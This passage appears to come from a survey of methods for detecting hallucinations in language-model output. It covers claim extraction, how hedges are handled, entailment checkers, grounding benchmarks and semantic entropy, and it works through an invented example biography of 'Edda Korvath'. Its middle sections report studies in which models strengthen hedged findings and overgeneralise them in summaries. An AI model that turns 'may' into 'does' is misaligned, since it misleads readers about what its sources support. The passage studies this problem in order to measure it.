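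The last column shows how often lost context changed the verdict. Suppose an answer mentions that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor writes only "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find him opposing regulation in healthcare, and the checker would reject a claim that the answer never made. To test for this, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model add all the missing context to each claim, then checked both versions against search results. Even with Claimify, about one verdict in nine changed (the figures are for Google searches).

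They deliberately did not score how finely each method splits an answer. The sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but a method could keep splitting until it reached claims such as "California exists".

GPT-4o did both the extraction and the grading, which is a reason for some caution. When the researchers checked samples by hand, though, they disagreed with only 5 of 80 entailment labels and 3% of the coverage labels. Claimify had the best overall balance in this test, but its lead over VeriScore came from coverage, as the two were statistically tied on entailment.

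### How good are newer extractors?

Claim extraction now works well on simple factual text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims extracted from 15 responses, some of them biographies. One claim misstated the response, 13 were unclear without context, and the reviewers found three omissions.

Claim counts differ more between extractors when the text is harder. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three extractors using the same underlying model. On 157 biographies, the counts ranged only from 3,253 to 3,567 claims. On 200 LongFact responses, which include more abstract subjects, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore 10,686. RefChecker has to fit every claim into a subject, a relation and an object, and up to 9% of its LongFact claims failed an entailment check. For TriQua, the paper's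 own method, the figure was at most 2%.

TriQua handles claims that are partly right. It stores a core fact and attaches details such as time or place as separate qualifiers, each of which can pass or fail. Korvath's medal would count as supported and the year 1934 as unsupported. A natural TriQua version of the whole answer has seven units, four of them supported, for a score of 57%. On the biographies, scores computed this way differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 9 to 10 when each claim passed or failed as a whole. Part of that gain is expected because the human scores come from *FActScore*, where annotators also counted very small facts.

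Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, check for omissions more directly. They list the names, dates and numbers in a sentence and require every one to appear in the extracted claims, because losing a single name or date can reverse a verdict. If any are missing, their software tries to put them back.

Other researchers tailor the extractor to the checker. Tran and colleagues report that this approach, used in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), improved fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points. If the best way to split a sentence depends on the checker, there may be no single correct list of claims.

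Splitting a claim isn't always worthwhile. When Liu and colleagues gave a model short claims together with the evidence, it did slightly better judging each claim whole (an F1 of 86.2) than after splitting it with TriQua (85.9). With a smaller model, the gap was about four points. After splitting, if the model wrongly rejects one part, the whole claim is rejected. But for a long answer with many independent claims, a single verdict wouldn't show which of them are false.

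### What happens to hedges

Suppose a model writes that a scientist "possibly died in 1971" and the extractor changes this to "she died in 1971". The checker then judges a stronger claim than the model made. This is an extraction error, because the hedged sentence can be true when the unhedged one is false, and so does not entail it. But a high average entailment rate can hide such errors. If 2% of claims contain a hedge and the extractor removes half of those hedges, the rate falls by only one percentage point.

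The prompt in *FActScore* has no instruction about hedges and no hedged sentence among its examples. SAFE reuses it with little change. The extraction prompt in *MaxIM* (2026) asks for self-contained sentences and forbids leaving out "any factual information", but doesn't specify whether that includes words like "possibly". The same prompt can be used on both summaries and source passages. If the extractor removed hedges from both, a radiology report that suggests lung disease and a paraphrase that asserts it would yield the same claim, and comparing the two claims would not reveal the overstatement.

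VeriScore's prompt excludes hypotheticals, such as statements with "would be". In one of its examples, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and adds that NBA history "might have been different", and only the quotation is extracted. Song and colleagues also trained a cheaper open-weight extractor, which they found sometimes "misses small words" and so makes claims less specific. It could easily drop a word like "possibly".

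Claimify classes speculation as unverifiable and removes it. For example, when a sentence says that human activities threaten certain organisms and that these "may not survive much longer", Claimify keeps the threat and drops the forecast. This avoids overstating the forecast but leaves it unchecked. The coverage test doesn't penalize Claimify for the omission, because the test also treats speculation as unverifiable.

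Liu and colleagues give an explicit rule that TriQua should keep words like "can" and "may" inside the claim. In one of their examples, a chemical stays "potentially carcinogenic". But another example contains an opinion with the words "I suspect", and the correct output is an empty list. TriQua would therefore keep the hedge in "Her supervisor may have been Jonas Wrede" but would probably extract no claim from "I suspect her supervisor was Jonas Wrede", although the two sentences are about equally tentative.

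Literal copying is the simplest safeguard. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that requires claims "exactly as stated", however implausible. This is meant to stop the extractor from silently correcting the model's mistakes, but it should also protect hedges. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, guard against the same corrections with a worked example about an invented "Albert Einstan". The example splits a sentence while preserving its wording, which produces the odd claim that he "is widely regarded as a scientist".

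Extractors preserve attributions better than other hedges, but keeping an attribution changes what the checker has to verify. Claimify's prompt requires the extractor to keep who said something, and TriQua treats the act of saying it as the main fact. For example, Korvath's obituary wrongly dates her medal to 1934. "According to her obituary, she won the medal in 1934" becomes a true claim about what the obituary states, so the checker misses the wrong date unless the extractor also lists it as a separate claim.

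### Claim 4, three ways

These choices matter a lot for the sentence "Her supervisor was possibly Jonas Wrede." The rest of the answer still has two true claims and two false ones.

| What the extractor does with claim 4 | What the checker receives | Score of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the hedge | Edda Korvath's supervisor was Jonas Wrede | 2/5 = 40% |
| Drops the claim | Nothing | 2/4 = 50% |
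| Keeps the hedge | Edda Korvath's supervisor was possibly Jonas Wrede | 40% or 60%, depending on how the checker treats "possibly" |

Removing the hedge makes claim 4 look as firmly stated as claim 3, the medal date. Dropping hedged claims lets false ones go uncounted. If the model had also put "possibly" in claims 3 and 5, all three false claims would be dropped and the answer would score 100%. Keeping the hedge preserves what the model wrote, but a single verdict has to cover both the name and the "possibly".

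Recording each claim's strength separately would be better. FActScore, VeriScore and Claimify output each claim as a plain sentence, with no field for strength. TriQua's structure is suitable because it already separates time, place and source from the core fact, but its prompt keeps hedges inside the relation. With an added strength field, claim 4 would have the content "Edda Korvath's supervisor was Jonas Wrede" and the strength "possibly". The checker could mark the content false, and a separate measure could compare the hedge with the model's intrinsic confidence of 0.3.

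## How is a claim checked against documents?

Checking a claim against documents means comparing it with text from another source and deciding whether that text supports it. Sometimes the user supplies the text, as when a model summarises a report, and the check measures source faithfulness. In other cases the software searches for evidence itself, usually on the open web, and the check comes closer to measuring truth.

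A checker given a document can't consult the wrong source, but it will accept any error in that document, such as the wrong medal date in Edda Korvath's obituary. A checker that searches the web might find a source more reliable than the obituary, a less reliable one, or nothing.

### From query to verdict

Suppose an extractor has produced the claim "Edda Korvath was the first to isolate solvarine". A checker that searches the web typically works in five steps:

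1. Write a search query. "Edda Korvath solvarine" favours pages that mention both names, while "who first isolated solvarine" could also find a page about Pavel Orsk that never mentions Korvath.
2. Retrieve pages. A search engine returns a ranked list.
3. Select passages. The software cuts the pages into blocks and keeps the ones most similar to the claim.
4. Judge entailment. A model decides whether the passages entail the claim.
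5. Give a verdict. The claim is supported if the passages entail it, and contradicted if they entail that it is false. If they do neither, the verdict is "not found".

With a supplied document, the first two steps drop out, and a short document needs no selection either.

SAFE runs five searches for each claim but reads only the short extracts in the search results. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that the evidence that settles a claim may be in a table or footnote that no extract shows. Their checker opens up to two web pages and one PDF per search and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so. A model then decides whether this is enough or whether to search again, up to five times.

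To compare the methods, two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling some 120 claims from ten answers. The new checker agreed with them on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, and SAFE did so 81.8% of the time. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

### Small checkers and large judges

The entailment judgement can come from a small model trained only for that task or from a prompted general-purpose language model, usually called a judge. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small checker with 770 million parameters, trained to spot realistic factual errors written by GPT-4. The checker matched GPT-4's accuracy at the time for one four-hundredth of the cost.

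The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools datasets of claims, each with a document and a human verdict. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the formula for its usual measure, which amounts to:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged)

A checker that passes every claim has a balanced accuracy of 50%. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* (2026) reported 79.5% for its own system, about level with the best published checkers. Its scores on individual datasets ranged from 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of expert questions, to 90.6%. When errors are rare, as in the example in the first section, a checker with 80% balanced accuracy can be right about only one in six of the claims it flags.

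Small checkers do worse when a claim takes several steps of reasoning to verify. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that MiniCheck fell well behind larger models on such claims. It also found that large models became strong checkers when given a few worked examples. After the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous cases, the ranking of four checkers with similar scores changed. A lead of a point or two on a benchmark may therefore reflect labelling mistakes.

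The choice of checker can more than double the reported hallucination rate. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit comments. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported, but a large-model judge flagged only 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. These figures alone don't show whether MiniCheck was too strict or the judge too lenient. The comparison between topics depended less on the checker, and finance had the highest rate under both.

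MiniCheck's low cost matters most when the user supplies the document. When the evidence must be found on the web, searching often costs more than checking. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an article for 1.4 cents and that fact-checking it cost 17.9 cents, including 11.5 cents for web searches. A free entailment model would have cut the fact-checking cost by only about a third.

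Rule-based tools are even cheaper for checking references. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that they run locally for a fraction of a cent per reference, while language models cost about a hundred times as much. Letting a model call tools made it another two to five times as expensive without a proportional gain. *HALLMARK* recommends language models mainly where invented references are common or a person reviews the flags, because false alarms add up when most references are genuine.

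### Where the process goes wrong

A wrong verdict can come from any step, and the weakest step depends on how much material the checker has to search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced errors on three datasets to the point where the reference evidence went missing, once with a small store of selected evidence and once with a full collection.

| Where the error arose | Selected evidence | Full collection |
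|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| Search did not return it | 0 | 28 |
| Passage selection dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| The evidence was complete but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |

Nearly all errors with selected evidence were errors of judgement, but most errors with the full collection came from missing evidence, which a better entailment model could not have fixed. The study defined complete evidence differently for the two columns on one dataset, so small differences between the columns mean little.

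A checker can also reach the right verdict without all the evidence, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it found what it needed. For 60 claims in that dataset, the full collection lacked at least one page that the human annotators had cited. The checker still gave the right verdict on 23 of them, compared with 38 when it used the selected evidence.

A retrieved page may be wrong or out of date, like a 2024 page that names the US president. An entailment model can't correct for this because it treats the passage as true, so the checker also has to consider the page's date and reliability.

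A more avoidable mistake is to treat "not found" as "false". Many checkers, including those that LLM-AggreFact tests, use only two labels, so a claim that the evidence never mentions gets the same label as one it contradicts. Korvath's obituary leaves out her birthplace, so a two-way checker would mark the true claim about Graz as unsupported. That label is reasonable as a measure of faithfulness to the source, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

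When Fan and colleagues checked computer code, a search for a single function often found nothing because the model had defined the function elsewhere in its answer, so they had the judge read whole answers. For other subjects, they count a cited source that the judge can't find as a hallucination, unless the page is blocked or fails to load. This makes sense because a citation is of little use if nobody can find the source, but an obscure real source could be counted as invented.

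### Real citations that do not support the claim

A citation can be real and still not support the sentence it follows. In one answer that Fan and colleagues checked, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, but wrongly said that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have missed this error.

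Even when a model has to quote its sources exactly, the quotes may not fully support its claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Among claims with at least one genuine quote, the quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0%, depending on the model. Most of the others were partly supported, and quotes that gave no support or contradicted the claim were rare.

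Some of those partly supported claims were stated too strongly. *Verifiable by Construction* describes "strength inflation", such as turning a guideline's "should" into "must", and "scope inflation", such as applying advice for diabetic patients to all patients. A reader who sees a genuine quote beside such a claim has little reason to doubt it.

### How often models fail when they have a document

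*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark in which each model gets a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and must write a long answer using only that document. Judge models fail the whole answer if the document doesn't support every claim in it. They also fail answers that avoid the request, because a vague statement such as "The company faced challenges" is easy to support but useless.

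Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, updated the judges and retested 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. Each score is the average of the verdicts of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Using two judges reduces the risk that one favours its own company's models, but Google and OpenAI both had models in the test.

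The researchers compared the judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The precision and recall they report imply the following counts.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly failed, of 252 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| Passing every answer | 0 | 252 passed, none failed | 78.8% | 50.0% |

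A judge that passed every answer would have the highest plain accuracy, so balanced measures are necessary. More importantly, the judges wrongly fail many good answers. If they made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it appears. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages, though the judges' mistakes could also favour one model's style over another's.

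### How often models fail with and without web search

HalluHard tests whether web search stops models from making unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. They told each model to cite its sources, then had another model ask two follow-up questions. To limit costs, they used 100 questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. For programming, they used all 200 questions and judged each answer as a whole. The table gives the percentage of claims or programming answers that failed.

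| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did no better in law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming. Both models date from late 2025, and the more capable models from each company generally did better, so current models may well have lower rates.

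Search eliminated most invented references. On research questions, the share of claims with a wrong or untraceable reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support remained common, at 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to PDFs, which the models could find but not open.

A true claim fails if its citation is wrong, and a claim with only partial support also fails, so these rates don't mean that a third of what the models wrote was false. The questions were also deliberately hard. On LongFact, which asks about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had an error rate of around 1% even without search.

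*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) was an early test of whether search prevents hallucination in legal research. It tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve legal documents before answering, and each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Since then, general-purpose models have become able to search for themselves, and an automated judge can now read the sources they cite. HalluHard (Fan and colleagues) took 200 of its 250 legal questions from the Stanford study. Its figures can't show whether the legal tools have improved, because it tested only general-purpose models and scored single claims rather than whole answers.

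### When the source hedges

Checking a claim against a document can catch overstatement as well as factual errors. A trial report that a drug "may reduce" blood pressure doesn't entail that the drug "reduces" it, so a strict checker should reject the stronger claim even though it names the right drug and effect.

A claim stated too weakly is harder to catch than one stated too strongly. If the source says a drug reduces blood pressure and the summary says it "may reduce" blood pressure, the summary would pass, because the source's claim entails the weaker one, at least in standard logic. To catch this error, the checker could also test whether the summary's claim entails the source's claim. That works for matched pairs of claims but not for a whole summary, which always leaves something out.

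Models often state claims more strongly when they rewrite them. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia". The models had to summarise the documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Without an instruction to preserve uncertainty, they kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five expressions into definite statements. Adding the instruction didn't fully prevent this. The rates are approximate because the expressions were identified by a rule-based program that was right about 82% of the time in a manual check.

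Belem and colleagues found the same tendency in paraphrases of single sentences. Most of the models they tested raised the certainty of a text 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made the tendency worse for medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For science news, instructions that included a request to preserve certainty reduced the share of rewrites with any change in certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%.

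Some checkers have explicit rules against overstatement. *HalluHard* prompts its judge to reject paraphrases that add certainty beyond the source. Liu and colleagues use a prompt to fail any extracted claim that drops "might", "could", "probably" or "likely". They wrote it to test extractors, but the same rule would work for comparing a summary with its source.

Passage selection does little to separate firm claims from hedged ones, because the usual similarity scores barely change when a hedge is added. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) compared versions of the claim that Alice's clearance is "admin", on a scale where 1 means identical. An equally firm paraphrase scored 0.90, and a version presented as a rumour scored 0.87. A search could easily return the rumour instead of the official record, so the entailment judge has to detect the difference.

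### Summaries that generalise too far

Summaries can also overstate a finding by broadening it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* is the 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee whose comparison with human writers came up in the first section. They tested ten models on abstracts and articles from leading journals and looked for three changes:

- A finding about particular people becomes a general statement, such as "parental warmth is protective".
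- A result in the past tense becomes a present-tense fact. In one example, coffee that "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them.
- A description becomes a recommendation, as when evidence that patients benefit from a therapy becomes advice to use it.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such generalisation. The table gives the share of summaries that did.

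| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they didn't test this. All four models are now old, so the table is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

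The "nearly five times" in the comparison with human writers is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. If 30% of the human summaries generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as many. Experts wrote the human summaries for a medical journal's digest, so the models were also being compared with a high standard.

Not every generalisation is an error. The original researchers may have been too cautious, and readers often want to know what a result means for them. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries only with their sources, so a summary could fail their test but still be right about the evidence.

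Broadening and strengthening are separate problems, and one remedy may not work for both. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalisations at temperature zero, while Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token raised certainty more often. A hedge doesn't prevent broadening. Many of the generalised summaries contained "suggests" or "may", so a checker that only looked for missing hedges would pass them.

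### Do entailment models notice?

Neither study reports whether MiniCheck or a similar entailment model would have flagged these summaries, so the evidence is indirect. Belem and colleagues tested older, small classifiers that score the certainty of one text at a time. These gave almost every text a high score and missed changes the researchers had made on purpose. GPT-5.4-mini did better when it was given both texts and asked which was more certain. Its answers correlated with the average human judgement at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator.

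Asking a model only whether a document supports a claim may work less well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words like "might" and "probably". Most leaned towards either "yes" or "no" regardless of the inference. A judge model that leans towards "yes" would accept the claim that a treatment "reduces" something when the document says only that it "may reduce" it. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, suggests that models overuse general statements in summaries because they overrate the credibility of such statements. If so, they might also miss overly general statements when checking someone else's summary.

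The best approach at present is probably to show a large model the source and the claim together and ask explicitly whether the claim is stronger or broader than the source. *Verifiable by Construction* did something similar by naming both kinds of inflation in its criteria. A small entailment model might also work, but its developers would need to train it on examples of dropped hedges and broadened findings.

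### The five claims about Edda Korvath

Suppose a checker has to judge the five claims in the model's answer, and it finds a reliable reference work that contains all the facts we stipulated about Korvath.

| | Claim in the answer | What the reference work states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was born in Graz | She was born in Graz | Supported |
| 2 | She completed her doctorate in 1921 | She completed it in 1921 | Supported |
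| 3 | She won the Aldermark Medal in 1934 | She won it in 1938 | Contradicted |
| 4 | Her supervisor was possibly Jonas Wrede | Her supervisor was Lena Hask | Contradicted |
| 5 | She was the first to isolate solvarine | Pavel Orsk isolated it first | Contradicted |

The checker flags all three false claims, including the solvarine claim, which the model repeated 20 times out of 20. It flags claim 4 despite the hedge because a source firmly names Hask as Korvath's supervisor, which rules out Wrede if Korvath had only one. Claim 4 gets the same verdict as the medal date, so the verdict doesn't reflect the doubt the model expressed.

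Claim 2 passes, although the model gave a different year in 12 of 20 repeated answers. The reference work states the year as firmly as the answer does, so comparing the two can't reveal that the model was guessing. If the reference work had put the doctorate "probably in 1921", a checker that compares strength would have flagged the answer's firm wording.

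## What can be learned by asking the model again?

Asking a model the same question several times shows how settled its answer is. A guess, like the year of Edda Korvath's doctorate, tends to change from one sample to the next, while a settled answer recurs.

Farquhar and colleagues report that a model given identical instructions to identify the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (KRAS G12D). Either answer looks plausible to someone who sees only one.

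### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, compares each sentence of an answer with other answers to the same prompt. It needs only the text, so it works with models that run on a company's servers and hide their internal numbers. The steps are:

1. Split the original answer into sentences.
2. Ask for N more answers to the same prompt, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
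3. Judge whether each new answer supports each sentence. In one version, a language model does this, and the software records 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no".
4. Average the N scores for each sentence. A high average means that the other answers rarely support it.

For the claims about Korvath, this gives scores of 0 for her birthplace and for solvarine, 0.6 for the doctorate, and 0.7 for the medal and the supervisor. Each score is one minus the model's intrinsic confidence, because every repeated answer in the example makes a definite claim on all five points. Real biographies may not address every point. If a new answer never mentions the medal, this version counts the omission as a "no", because the answer doesn't support the claim about the medal.

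### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, the measure of how widely answers spread over different meanings, in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues tested it more widely in 2024 and extended it to long answers. It takes four steps:

1. Sample. The model answers the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, as "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
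3. Estimate probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a group is the sum over its answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If pᵢ is the probability of group i, the formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Long sentences have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. To adjust for this in the third step, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them, then rescale the group probabilities to sum to 1. They note that this averaging has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can be used as its probability. This simpler "discrete" version performed about as well.

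The grouping step stops differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. If a model phrased the answer "Paris" in ten equally likely ways, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30, over wordings and 0 over meanings.

### The five claims again

Suppose the 20 repeated answers about Korvath's medal fall into groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4, each with a different year. Using the discrete version,

−(0.30 ln 0.30 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.20 ln 0.20) ≈ 1.38

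The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Raising e to this value gives about 4, so the answers are almost as spread out as four equally likely ones.

| | Claim | Truth | Groups among 20 answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in Graz | True | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | Doctorate in 1921 | True | 8, 6, 6 | 1.09 |
| 3 | Medal in 1934 | False | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 1.38 |
| 4 | Supervisor possibly Jonas Wrede | False | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 1.38 |
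| 5 | First to isolate solvarine | False | 20 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the method flags claims 2, 3 and 4. It catches two of the three false claims, wrongly flags the true claim about the doctorate, and does not flag the solvarine claim. The AUROC over these five claims is 0.75. Of the six pairs of one false and one true claim, four are in the right order, one is tied, and one is reversed.

The solvarine claim passes because entropy is calculated only from the model's answers, without reference to the facts of Korvath's life. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood will repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors, along with systematic failures of reasoning, from what they try to detect. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly notes that explanations can be statistically confident and still invalid.

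Entropy also scores the question rather than any one answer. Suppose the model gave 1938, the correct year, in 18 of 20 repeats and 1934 in the other two. The entropy would be only about 0.33, so the question would not be flagged. But a user who received "1934" would have a wrong answer that 18 repeats contradict, and SelfCheckGPT would give that answer a score of 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their short-answer tests because they judge a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1, which is usually the model's most probable one.

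Claims 3 and 4 have the same entropy because the calculation doesn't include the hedge on claim 4. Deciding whether "possibly" suits an entropy of 1.38 requires a separate measure of wording.

### How well did it work?

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They ran six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 test questions from each set, which gave 30 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer to decide whether it was correct.

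| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its own answer is true, after seeing alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of answers over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on numbers inside the network | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning therefore improves on naive entropy by about 0.10. Its averages stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so its disadvantage may be smaller with current models, which are far more capable than those tested.

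These figures include every wrong answer, even consistent errors that the method isn't meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors. They also infer that arbitrary errors are a main kind of mistake, since semantic entropy beat methods that can in theory detect other kinds. The test doesn't establish this for ordinary use, because the researchers had removed background passages from the questions to make them harder and induce such errors, which probably made guessing more common.

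Farquhar and colleagues took this AUROC as a sign that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had suggested, but Yona and colleagues later cited it as evidence that confidence measures can't separate right from wrong answers well enough to eliminate hallucinations. They also cited two 2025 studies, in which GPT-4 reached an AUROC of at most 0.79 on medical questions and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. The two views are compatible, since a score can be informative and still miss many errors.

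### Longer answers

A biography makes many claims, so its repeated versions can differ without disagreeing. One may describe the subject's family where another describes her career. Farquhar and colleagues first tried regenerating each sentence and found that this mostly measured such changes of topic. Their solution is to turn each claim back into questions:

1. Split the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, have a language model write six questions that the claim could answer. For claim 3, one might be "When did Edda Korvath win the Aldermark Medal?"
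3. Ask the original model each question three more times, requesting only a name, place or thing.
4. Compute the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. Average the result over the six questions.

They tested this on 150 claims, 45 of them wrong, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The discrete version of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When the researchers withheld the most suspect claims under each method, the remaining claims were more accurate with semantic entropy until about 20% had been withheld. Beyond that, P(True) did slightly better.

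Mistakes came mainly from the written questions, some of which did not test the claimed fact. For the medal claim, the question "What field did she work in?" would get consistent answers and lower the average entropy, even though the model had guessed the year.

Asking for short answers also removes evidence of how strongly the model commits to an answer. Farquhar and colleagues asked for them because GPT-4 otherwise gave "long, convoluted and highly hedged answers". They still counted explicit abstentions, assigning the maximum uncertainty to a question if more than half of its answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

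### Temperature and the number of samples

The temperature setting can change the entropy even for the same model and question. A temperature T above zero raises each token's original probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The table applies this to the earlier example of a model choosing between three years, again treating each year as one token.

| Temperature | 1921 | 1922 | 1920 | Entropy |
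|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 78.6% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0.55 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A threshold chosen at one temperature may not suit another. A threshold of 0.8 would flag this question at a temperature of 0.5 but not at 0.1. At zero, the model would give the same year every time and appear certain, even though it gives that year a probability of only 40%. Farquhar and colleagues found that the exact sampling method made little difference, but they worked at temperature 1.

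A small number of samples can also make a guess look settled. If the four medal years have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, two answers will agree about 26% of the time, and three will all agree about 7% of the time. With ten answers, full agreement is almost impossible. The number of samples limits the score too, since the discrete entropy of N answers can't exceed ln N. Three answers can score at most 1.10, so they can't distinguish a choice between three years from one between ten.

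### Which answers mean the same thing?

The entropy also depends on the model that groups the answers. One question in the 2024 examples was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One printed sample said "1998" and two said "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the software put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. These three samples alone give an entropy of 0.64.

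A hedge can have the same effect. Suppose a model answers "Jonas Wrede" ten times and "possibly Jonas Wrede" ten times. The firm answer entails the hedged one but not the reverse, so a strict check would create two groups with an entropy of 0.69, even though every answer names the same person.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule. Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This merges the BSkyB answers, but the result can depend on the order they come in. For example, the model might answer "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both full dates match it, so all three form one group and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 March 1998" contradicts it and starts a second group, which raises the entropy to 0.64.

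Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this dependence on order by letting an answer belong partly to several groups. They first give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = √(closeness in topic and wording × mutual entailment)

Two answers get a high similarity only if both parts are high. "She won it in 1934" and "She won it in 1938" might score 0.95 for closeness but only 0.02 for mutual entailment, giving a similarity of about 0.14. The software uses the similarities to compute how strongly each answer belongs to each group, then how varied the groups are.

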